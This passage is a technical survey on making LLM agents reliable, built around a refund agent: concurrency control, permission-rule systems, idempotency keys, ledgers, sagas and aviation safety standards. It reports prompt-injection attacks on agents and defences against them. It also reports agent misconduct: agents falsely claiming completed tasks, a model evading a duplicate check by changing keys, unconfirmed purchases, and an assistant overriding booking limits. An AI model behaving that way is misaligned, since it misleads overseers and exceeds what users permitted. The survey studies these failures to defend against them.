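In the study that defined the four anomalies, Khan measured much lower costs for the classical methods. A form of optimistic control used about 8% more tokens on one workload, and on the others its added cost was hard to distinguish from normal variation. Locking added almost no cost on two of the three workloads. On the third, in which three agents handled a support ticket, it raised the cost to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

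The difference arises mainly from how much work a conflict wastes. Khan protected one operation at a time, in which an agent reads data, generates a response and writes the result, so a conflict wastes a single response. Lyu and colleagues protected the agent's whole task, so a conflict can waste everything the agent has done.

A further test by Khan made this relationship explicit. With up to 16 agents competing for the same data, the extra token use followed

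extra tokens ≈ 108% × *a*,

where *a* is the share of attempts that the software aborted. If half the attempts fail, agents use about 54% more tokens. Each abort costs roughly one repeated response.

Some of Khan's other figures are low because work was left unfinished. In the workload with an editor and a reviewer, both methods discarded the reviewer's changes in every session and did not redo them. A business that needed those changes would have to pay for another attempt. The competition test is a better guide because it counted the repeated responses.

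Developers can reduce overhead by protecting short operations where the task allows. But this would not have prevented the canary fault, which arose from the way two whole tasks overlapped.

### Rules about which calls an agent may make

Other tools check whether an agent should make a particular kind of call at all. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing these checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and the software asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. The software intercepts the agent's loop before each action and applies any matching rule, which takes only milliseconds.

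In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. The robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of those same hazards, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would handle unfamiliar ones. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules from examples, its rules caught about 71% of the hazards.

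*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the calls its task requires. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the arguments, so an agent might be allowed to message Alice but nobody else. Forbidding rules take priority, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an explanation and can try something else.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before reading any outside data. It can propose changes as the task develops, but an attacker might influence those proposals by planting instructions in an email or web page. Progent therefore uses a logic solver to compare the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically unless they permit a call that the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. Only 6% of updates in the tests needed approval.

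On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks that agents completed. The software approved every expansion automatically in that test, and with human review the rate fell to zero. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

Neither tool would reliably prevent the double refund. Progent would allow both payments, because paying refunds is the agent's job. An AgentSpec rule could read the order's status, but only in a separate step before the payment, which leaves the same gap as any other early check.

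### False alarms

Rules that don't fit the task can also block a lot of legitimate work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo. Each rule required approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something or transferring money. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks by planted instructions, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In banking tasks, where moving money is normal, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

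At these rates, most alarms in ordinary use would be false. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the rules would raise more than 400 false alarms for every attack they caught. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

The 29.3% is largely due to the recordings, which contain no approvals for these tasks. A rule that required approval therefore flagged every risky action, whether or not a real user would have approved it. The recordings also lack timestamps, so the rules could not use conditions such as "approved within the last 24 hours". The figure reflects how general rules perform on incomplete records, and a company that logged its approvals could expect fewer false alarms.

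More specific rules can use the run's history, for example by checking where the agent got the details of the person it is about to pay. These rules worked better, but an attacker who planted one line of text could hide 94–99% of the runs that a simple version would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying the payment details to the lookup that produced them. The fix stopped the attack they tested and caused no additional false alarms.

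## Retries, lost replies and undoing actions

A commit guard controls which copy of the refund agent may pay, but it doesn't show whether the payment went through. Suppose a copy claims order 1001, asks the payment service to refund $40, and then crashes or never receives a reply. The database still shows the order as claimed, so no other copy will process it.

### What a missing reply can mean

Whoever takes over the order can retry, assume success or stop. If the first request went through, a retry pays the customer $80. If the request never arrived, assuming success leaves the customer unpaid and the record marked "refunded", so nobody will look into it. Stopping avoids both mistakes, but the customer waits until someone finds out what happened.

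Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, add a fourth possibility, undoing the action without knowing whether it happened. If the shop charged the customer $40 to reverse a refund that never went through, the customer would be $40 worse off.

When no reply arrives, the caller cannot safely choose whether to retry because it cannot tell what happened. The network may have lost the request, or the service may have made the payment and the network lost the reply. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the payment will happen later.

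Checking the list of payments before retrying helps if the service has already paid, but not if the request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this for any service that cannot recognise repeats. If the original request is lost, the only way to complete the refund is to send another, so an agent that always finishes within time *T* must send one by then. Now suppose the original is merely late by a time *δ*, and new payments take a time *λ* to appear in the list. If

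*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost. It therefore sends a second request, the original arrives afterwards, and the customer receives two refunds.

Li measured how often agents duplicate an action when no reply arrives, using a simulation of six services with nine models and 25,930 runs. When the service had acted and only the reply was missing, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. The same models duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

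Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

### A key that identifies the refund

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The payment service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. This also prevents a double payment when the original request arrives after the retry, because both carry the same key.

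In Li's simulation, only some services accepted keys at first. Adding a key option to every write that was unsafe to repeat cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The duplicates in those tests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

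It therefore matters who chooses the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs containing several tool calls. If the third call fails, the agent may rewrite the program and run all three again, even though the first two have already taken effect. Among 143 such recoveries with a clear outcome, 30 did further harm. Weighting the sample to match the larger set of runs gave an estimate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Most of the runs used older models on simulated shopping tasks, but the failures arose naturally, without fault injection.

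In a follow-up with 17 cases and one model, gpt-oss-20b, letting the model supply the keys did not detectably reduce the harm. The software detected three repeats of completed work, and each time the model bypassed the check by using a new key.

Computing the key from the contents of the request has the opposite weakness. If a customer returned two $20 shirts from one order, the two refund requests would be identical and the key would block the second. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, content-based keys would have caught all the damaging writes in only about half of the harmful recoveries (between 14 and 18 of 30, depending on how strictly the software compared requests). In 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, they would also have matched writes that the task required. No key can stop a recovery that makes a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, and a third of the harmful recoveries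 did not involve duplicates.

It is better for the runtime to derive the key from the debt, for example "order 1001, returned item 2". *Mnemosyne* (2026) takes this approach and describes an agent that tries to charge the same hotel deposit twice by changing only the payment provider's key. The software rejects the second charge because it tracks the deposit itself.

Keys can also expire. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognises repeats for 24 hours by default, so retrying Friday's failed refund on Monday could send it twice. A runtime can't rely on the Model Context Protocol's label for tools that are safe to repeat, either. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the label has no place for a key, and that none of the protocol's standard labels shows how to check an action's outcome or undo it.

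### The ledger and reconciliation

After a crash, the runtime has to know which refunds were under way and which keys they used. It therefore needs a ledger, a record on disk that survives the crash. The order of steps matters:

1. The runtime claims the order and saves the refund's key and amount in the same database transaction.
2. It marks the refund as in progress.
3. It sends the request to the payment service with the key.
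4. When the reply arrives, it saves the result and marks the refund as complete.

If the runtime wrote the entry only after paying, a crash between the two would leave a payment without a record. Writing the entry first ensures that every payment is recorded, but a crash can then leave an entry for a payment that was never made. An entry marked "in progress" looks the same whether the crash came just before step 3 or just after it.

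To reconcile the entry, the runtime queries the payment service using that key. If the service has paid, the runtime marks the refund as complete. If the service has no record of the key, the runtime sends the request again with the same key, in case the original is only late. If the query gets no answer, the refund stays open. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, likewise blocks automatic retries of an action with an unknown outcome until reconciliation provides enough evidence.

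### Xu's fault-injection study

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these mechanisms separately in November 2026. The full design checked permissions, kept a ledger, attached keys that the target honoured, reconciled after crashes and sealed its records against tampering. Xu compared it with three simpler designs and with versions of the full design that each lacked one part. The tests covered ten classes of fault, including crashes at different points, lost replies, failed disk writes and repeated requests, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

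| Test | Full design | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects after a crash or a repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler design |
| Outcome still unknown after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Effects with no final ledger entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |

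The version without reconciliation still had a ledger and keys, and it never repeated an effect, but after every one of those 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. A shop with that design would never pay a refund twice, but it would have to investigate each interrupted refund by hand.

The simpler designs had no protection against repeats, so their failures are unsurprising. A later set of trials with lost or delayed replies helps explain why they did not fail every time. The simpler designs repeated the effect in all 66 trials that added an alert or updated a ticket, but in none of the 34 that moved a case from one status to another. The target accepted a status change only from the expected earlier status, so it refused the repeat. This is the same kind of conditional write described in the previous section, and it also happens to stop some duplicates.

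On Windows, the full design completed 3.0 operations a second, about one-seventh of the simplest design's 20.6. Its median operation took about 91 milliseconds longer, which is negligible when a model needs 30 seconds to respond. A more serious problem appeared when Xu made the disk writes for evidence fail. The full design left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark an action as complete without that evidence.

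Xu ran everything on a single host, against a target Xu had built, which handled keys correctly. A real payment service may lose keys, answer status queries late or fail along with the network. The trials also replayed 96 recorded model responses from only 24 cases, the same ones on both platforms. Even if the 200 trials had been independent, seeing no repeats would only put an upper bound of 1.5% on the repeat rate, by the rule of three. The study shows what each mechanism contributes, but not how often a deployed agent would fail.

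### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept keys, so runtimes often have to check whether an action has taken effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports tests of a wrapper that makes this check, retries at most once, and also attaches keys. The results, reported in August 2026, cover 300 runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs for each combination of two tasks, three fault levels, and the agent with or without the wrapper. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

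| Runs with duplicates | Low faults | Medium faults | High faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer task, no wrapper | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Customer task, wrapper | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Invoice task, no wrapper | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Invoice task, wrapper | 0% | 16% | 20% |

At the high fault level, success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%, but 20% of those runs contained a duplicate action, so not every customer received exactly one message. Mansoor and colleagues' success condition for the task covers the customer's status and activation date, but not the number of messages.

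A separate experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. The agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it retried blindly, 80% when it checked but never retried, and 72% when it checked and then retried if necessary. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show that retrying after a check does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the unprotected agent was prompted to retry without checking. Stronger models check without a wrapper. When Li added a similar wrapper to Claude Opus 5.5, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once stayed at 77%. Mansoor and colleagues also include the agent's identity in the key, so two copies of the refund agent would produce different keys for the same refund.

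### Rebuilding a run from its log

A crash can also erase the agent's place in a longer task. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal solve this by saving the result of every completed step in a log. After a crash, the engine replays the workflow's code from the beginning. It reuses the saved results for completed steps, as the recording tool Chronicle does, then executes the remaining steps normally.

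This works only if the code makes the same choices each time it receives the same results. A language model does not, so the engine must also save each model response as a step. Temporal (2025) gives the example of a travel agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. If the model planned the trip again, it might choose Japan, and the customer would have tickets to both places. With the saved response, the agent goes on to look for hotels in Whistler. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores saved model responses and tool results when it returns an agent to an earlier point.

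If a model call fails before the engine has saved its response, the engine must run the call again. The new response may differ, as Mistral AI warns users of its workflow engine. This difference is harmless if no action has relied on the unsaved response.

Replies can still be lost when an engine runs the steps. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, if a step finishes but the machine running it crashes before reporting back, the engine runs the step again. If the step is a payment, the payment service has to recognise the repeat. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* therefore tells developers to generate the key inside a saved step, because a key generated elsewhere would change on replay and allow a second charge. For services that don't accept keys, developers can have the engine attempt a step only once, which replaces the risk of a double payment with the risk of no payment.

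Temporal suggests building the idempotency key from the identifiers of the workflow and the step. This prevents duplicates when a step is retried after a crash, but not when a customer presses "submit" twice and starts two workflows. A key based on the item being returned prevents duplicates in both cases. Workflow engines also can't prevent them when a model responds to an error by writing a new program, as in the recoveries described above, because the engine treats the rewritten calls as new steps.

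### Sagas and what they cannot undo

When an agent can't finish a task, the runtime may have to reverse what the agent has already done. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long task divided into steps, each with a compensating action registered in advance. For a hotel booking, the compensating action is a cancellation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. CoAgent's saved undo information serves a similar purpose.

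A compensating action is a new action and does not erase the old one. It can fail, or its reply can be lost, so it also needs a key and a ledger entry. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

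An email is even harder to undo, because the sender cannot make the recipient forget it and can only send a correction. Other people may also act on something before the agent withdraws it. If a supplier starts work after receiving an offer, retracting the offer does not undo that work, and the saga has no compensating action for it.

### Putting irreversible actions last

An irreversible action causes trouble when something after it fails. If each later step *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of failing for good, independently of the others, the chance of being left with an action that the agent should have undone is

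1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*),

where the product covers only the steps after the irreversible one. In a ten-step task where each step fails 2% of the time, an irreversible first step leaves a 17% chance (1 − 0.98⁹). If it comes last, there are no later steps and the chance is zero. Irreversible actions should therefore come last, and any that must come earlier should need separate approval from someone who can judge the risk.

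The runtime has to enforce that approval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Models also don't reliably take more care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, the agents in Li's tests repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

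The refund agent breaks the rule if it emails the customer to confirm the payment, because the shop cannot reliably recover the money or recall the email, and only one of them can come last. The email has to follow the payment, or it might confirm a refund that never happens. This order is safe because a failed email is no reason to reverse the payment. The runtime can keep trying to send it, and a second copy would do little harm. The corrected rule is that every step whose failure would require undoing the task must come before the first irreversible action, and only steps that the runtime can safely retry until they succeed may come after it.

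Even the corrected rule fails if the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, because one may sell out after the agent has booked the other. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that software above the two booking services cannot guarantee both bookings or neither unless the services cooperate, for example by holding a reservation until the agent confirms it. Without holds, the agent can only reduce the expected loss. If the hotel has a 1% chance of selling out in the meantime and the flight 5%, the expected loss is €9 if the agent books the €900 flight first and €35 if it books the €700 hotel first. A person who approves the purchase can accept that risk or choose a refundable fare.

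In a negotiation, the agent cannot even reorder its actions to leave the offer until everything else is settled, because it has to send the offer before it can learn whether the supplier will accept. The shop can require approval for each offer, or limit the agent to offers the shop is willing to honour.

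## What the standards for safety-critical software demand

A developer who uses every technique described so far still has to decide how much checking is enough. Industries whose software can kill people use standards to decide this. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and IEC 61508 covers the electronic systems that keep industrial plants safe. Both require more work when a failure could cause more harm.

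### Levels, objectives and independent review

DO-178C defines five software levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. At each level, developers must meet a set of objectives, such as showing that their tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, someone who did not do the work must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check | Code that tests must cover |
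|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition (MC/DC, explained below) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Zietsman (2026) emphasises in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that evidence is not sufficient just because it exists. A test report counts only if it demonstrates the property developers cite it for, under the conditions where the claim applies.

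IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A protection system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once in 10 demands at SIL 1 and less than once in 10,000 at SIL 4. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware breakdowns. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead recommends software development techniques for each level. For example, it recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and "highly recommends" them at SIL 4, where engineers must justify omitting them. Higher levels also require a more independent assessor, ranging from a separate person to a separate organisation.

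A certificate under either standard therefore shows mainly that developers followed a prescribed process. It does not measure how often the software fails, and testing could not confirm failure rates as low as the most critical systems need. IEC 61508 does allow a statistical argument from operating history, but few projects have enough history for the higher safety integrity levels.

The record in aviation is still very good. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports no commercial crash attributed to a failure in software built and certified under DO-178. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, claim more narrowly that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify software against its requirements, and that the fault in every case was in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor,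 a hazard the engineers had not dealt with. The record does not show how much DO-178C contributed, since aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots.

### From hazard to test

DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements through to code and tests. Hazard analysis supplies the start of the chain. For the shop's payment tool, it could run as follows:

1. Hazard: a customer receives two refunds for one returned item.
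2. System requirement: the shop pays at most once for each returned item.
3. Software requirement: the payment tool claims the item before paying and refuses to pay if the claim fails.
4. Code: a database command that records a claim only if nobody has claimed the item.
5. Test: two programs claim the same item at the same moment, and exactly one succeeds.

A reviewer must also be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts as a defect, even if it works correctly. DO-178C applies this rule to code, but a similar rule for permissions would have exposed the overly broad token at PocketOS.

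### Three tests for one condition

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression in the code, and its conditions are the parts that make it up. Tests achieve MC/DC when they show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose the payment tool issues a refund only if the order is "paid and not yet refunded". Three tests are enough.

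| Test | Has the customer paid? | Has the shop refunded the order? | Should the tool pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the customer has paid, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether the shop has refunded the order. Test 1 alone would run every statement, and tests 1 and 2 would produce both outcomes of the decision. But if the code read the wrong field and always found "not refunded", only test 3 would expose the mistake. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

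Full MC/DC would not expose the double refund. When two copies of the agent run at the same time, each faces the situation in test 1 and correctly decides to pay. MC/DC covers the values in a single decision, not the order in which concurrent programs make their decisions.

Code coverage means almost nothing for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100%. The program that runs a network is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which the program treats as data. If a developer replaced a safe model with a dangerous one of the same design, the same lines of code would run. Some language models use only part of their weights for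 each token, but a test long enough to use all of them would be hardly more informative.

Traceability fails for the same reason. No engineer can identify the weights that implement "never refund an item twice" or show that the other weights do nothing harmful.

### Designs that allow fewer orderings

Engineers of critical systems restrict the design until few orderings of events are possible, rather than relying on testing to find ordering faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as constraining the world to fit the engineers' models, for example by making a system time-triggered, so that its parts act at times set by a clock.

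A fixed schedule gives each task a slot in a repeating cycle. If three tasks need at most 20, 30 and 25 milliseconds, engineers can run them one after another in a 100-millisecond cycle. Each task finishes before the next begins, so the tasks can run in only one order.

The shop could achieve much the same by processing one refund at a time. If each refund takes *S* seconds and the queue is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait is

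*ρS* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

provided that requests arrive at random and at a steady rate. A thousand 60-second refunds a day would keep the queue busy 69% of the time, and the average wait would be 68 seconds. At 1,300 refunds a day it would be more than four and a half minutes, and at 1,440 the queue would never catch up.

Queueing only the requests that can conflict makes the wait much shorter. The shop could run ten queues and assign each order to one by its last digit. Two requests for order 1001 would then always join the same queue, and the average wait would fall to about two seconds. The runtime must not replace a stalled copy while that copy might still act.

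Partitioning separates programs that share a computer. The operating system gives each program its own memory and time slots, so a crash or overrun in one cannot disturb the others. An agent runtime can similarly use separate credentials and storage, and limit the number of calls. At PocketOS, a proper barrier between staging and production would have prevented the deletion. But partitioning doesn't help when agents need to work on the same thing. The repair agent and the canary agent both had to read the same cluster, so separating them would have prevented the fault but also stopped them from doing their work.

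Restricted tasking limits what concurrent programs may do. The Ravenscar profile, a subset of the Ada programming language, fixes the number of tasks at start-up and forbids tasks from aborting one another. These limits make it practical to analyse the timing of the whole program. A runtime could likewise forbid agents from creating helper agents during a run, and carry out tool calls one at a time in the order requested. Carrying out calls in order would have prevented the fault in Khan's deployment test, where the models always requested the five steps in the right order. Running calls one at a time is slower, though a runtime can still carry out independent reads in parallel.

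Fixed schedules also require a limit on each task's execution time. Engineers find the longest path through the code and the slowest behaviour of the processor, then check that every task fits its slot. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on a supplier's shared servers, but the runtime can set a deadline and safely discard a late model response, because the response has not yet had any effect. The runtime cannot safely ignore a late payment, because the payment may still go through.

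If the runtime refuses to act on anything the agent read more than 60 seconds ago, a record that changes once an hour has at most a 1 in 60 chance of having changed since the read. Such a deadline therefore reduces the risk of stale data but doesn't replace the commit guard. A short deadline also forces slow models to repeat their work.

### Four ways a refund can be unsafe

Engineers need to know the hazards before they can choose among these restrictions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions, even when no component has failed. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen.

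The *STPA Handbook* gives four ways a control action can be unsafe and describes the list as provably complete. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, could fail to engage on landing, engage during take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release too soon.

The last of these applies only to actions that have a duration, such as an agent's claim on an order, so it does not apply to a payment. The table applies the method to both actions.

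| How the action is unsafe | Example in the refund system | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A copy claims an order and crashes before paying money that the shop owes | Software must reconcile every open claim |
| Harmful in itself | A copy pays the wrong amount or the wrong customer | The payment tool must check the amount and the account |
| Wrong time or order | A copy pays after another has started the same refund | A successful claim must come before any payment |
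| Wrong duration | The runtime releases a claim while a payment is still in progress, and a second copy pays | The claim must last until the outcome is known |

The control diagram helps engineers find the ordering fault. The *STPA Handbook* describes an arrangement in which two controllers act on the same process without communicating, and warns about what each may assume about the other. Two copies of the refund agent fit this arrangement. When the engineers ask why a copy would pay at the wrong time, they should find the out-of-date "not refunded" status in its prompt.

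The list covers every category but can miss cases within them. For example, engineers whose diagram shows only one copy of the agent may never think of the double refund. STPA also considers the worst case and gives no probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to judge whether a hazard is common enough to justify an expensive remedy.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that wrong timing and wrong duration may be especially hard to deal with because AI and human controllers can work at very different speeds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left a person no realistic chance to step in.

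In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) used STPA to derive rules for a calendar agent. In their example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. One rule bars the agent from emailing private data to people who are not entitled to it. Another requires it to email every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

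Doshi and colleagues modelled the tools and rules in Alloy, a language with an automatic checker. The checker found leaks without the rules and none with them, in runs up to a limited length. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The ordering rule constrains each change separately, so two agents could still move the same meeting at the same time.

### What carries over to an agent

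The runtime and the tools are ordinary software, so developers can apply most of these demands to them directly. Developers need substitutes for the demands when they work with the model, and two of the demands have no substitute.

| Demand | Runtime and tools | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for every requirement | Carries over | Substitute: repeated runs with a stated error bound |
| Code coverage | Carries over | Substitute: coverage of the situations expected in use |
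| Independent review | Carries over | Substitute: independent evaluation of behaviour |
| Control of changes | Carries over | Substitute: new tests after a change to the model, prompt or tools |
| Bounded execution time | Carries over for tools the developer controls | Substitute: a deadline set by the runtime |
| Tracing each part to a requirement | Carries over | None |
| Showing that there are no unintended functions | Carries over | None |

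Change control matters more for agents than for most software, because the supplier may update the model without involving the developer. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers a similar problem with the software tools that aviation developers use. If a tool's operating environment changes, its earlier approval lapses unless the developer shows that it still applies.

Zietsman proposes a similar rule for system prompts and the instruction files that guide agents. Developers can review these documents even though they cannot inspect the model's reasoning in the same way. The proposal is sensible, though the paper also promotes Zietsman's own framework for writing such documents.

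### The draft standard for machine learning in aviation

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has worked since 2019 on substitute standards for the learned parts of aircraft systems. Its main standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE had earlier aimed for the end of 2025. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot.

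The draft treats a model and the software that processes its data as one unit. Developers must define what the unit should do, control the quality of the training data, and test the model on separate data. They must also check that it still performs as intended on the aircraft's hardware, which may handle numbers differently from the computers used for training.

The first issue covers only models that developers train in advance by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and that do not change in service. The highest level it allows is C, so developers cannot use it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes information security and human factors.

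The presentation does not mention language-model agents, but they appear to fall outside this scope. Developers usually refine language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. The committee has left that method for a second issue, and EUROCAE plans to publish a gap analysis for it by June 2027. Another obstacle is that a company that rents a language model usually cannot inspect its training data.

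Regulators have already approved ways to certify simpler models. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations that conventional processes can work up to level C for some uses, such as recognising runway signs.

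According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Such evidence would bring measurement back to a field that has relied mainly on process. It also suits language models better than evidence about process does, because their developers can't explain the weights.

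### Official guidance on agents in 2026

Governments have started to publish guidance specifically for agents. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate published the full guidance, in which the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend STPA because security problems often come from interactions between components.

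The guidance also describes a form of the check-to-use gap in which software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision. It says evaluators should vary the timing of tests and whether other agents are present. This could expose some ordering faults, but the guidance does not call for a systematic search through orderings.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the guidance after an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

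The addendum to Australia's technical standard for government AI, which DTA (2026) announced on 4 June, contains more specific design duties. Government agencies must define the order of tasks and the dependencies between them, and plan fail-safes such as automatic rollback. They must also evaluate whether an agent chooses suitable tools and passes them accurate values. The evaluation criteria do not mention interleavings, so an agency could meet them by testing one agent at a time.

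In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary, industry-led standards and researches agent identity and security. DO-178C grades aircraft software by the severity of failure and attaches objectives to each grade. Neither the NIST initiative nor the Australian and joint guidance does this for agents, so a company that lets an agent make payments still has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

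### Whether agents need new foundations

Some engineers would keep the existing standards, treat the model as untrusted and base the safety argument on the software around it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies this approach to cars under ISO 26262, whose safety levels rise from A to D. It pairs an AI component that performs a level D function with a simpler monitor verified to level B. If the AI component fails, the monitor puts the car into a safe state.

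The arrangement is reasonable, but level B looks too low for the monitor. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a level D requirement into two level B requirements only if independent parts meet both. If nobody can verify the AI component, the monitor has to meet level D by itself, so treating a model as untrusted moves the work to other software without reducing it.

Others argue that the existing standards lack the necessary theory. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) points out that generative AI rests on statistics rather than formal logic, so assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. Shaw adds that software engineers have never systematically compared their methods of assurance, which makes it hard to choose a good combination. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing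 safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them, while companies already use agents in safety-critical settings.

For the refund agent, each side is right about a different decision. The commit guard that blocks a second refund is ordinary software, and existing standards are adequate for it. Deciding whether a customer's explanation justifies a refund takes judgement that no simple program can check, so the shop has to rely on test results and human review. Existing standards offer little guidance on how much of either it needs.

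## Building an assurance case around an unpredictable component

The shop now has proofs, test results and reviews, and must decide whether together they justify letting the refund agent pay customers. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that a critic can find any weak steps.

### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

An assurance case starts with a top claim about the system, such as "the shop rarely pays a refund twice". An argument breaks that claim into smaller and smaller subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a proof or a test report. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, insist that engineers state and justify the reasons for each step.

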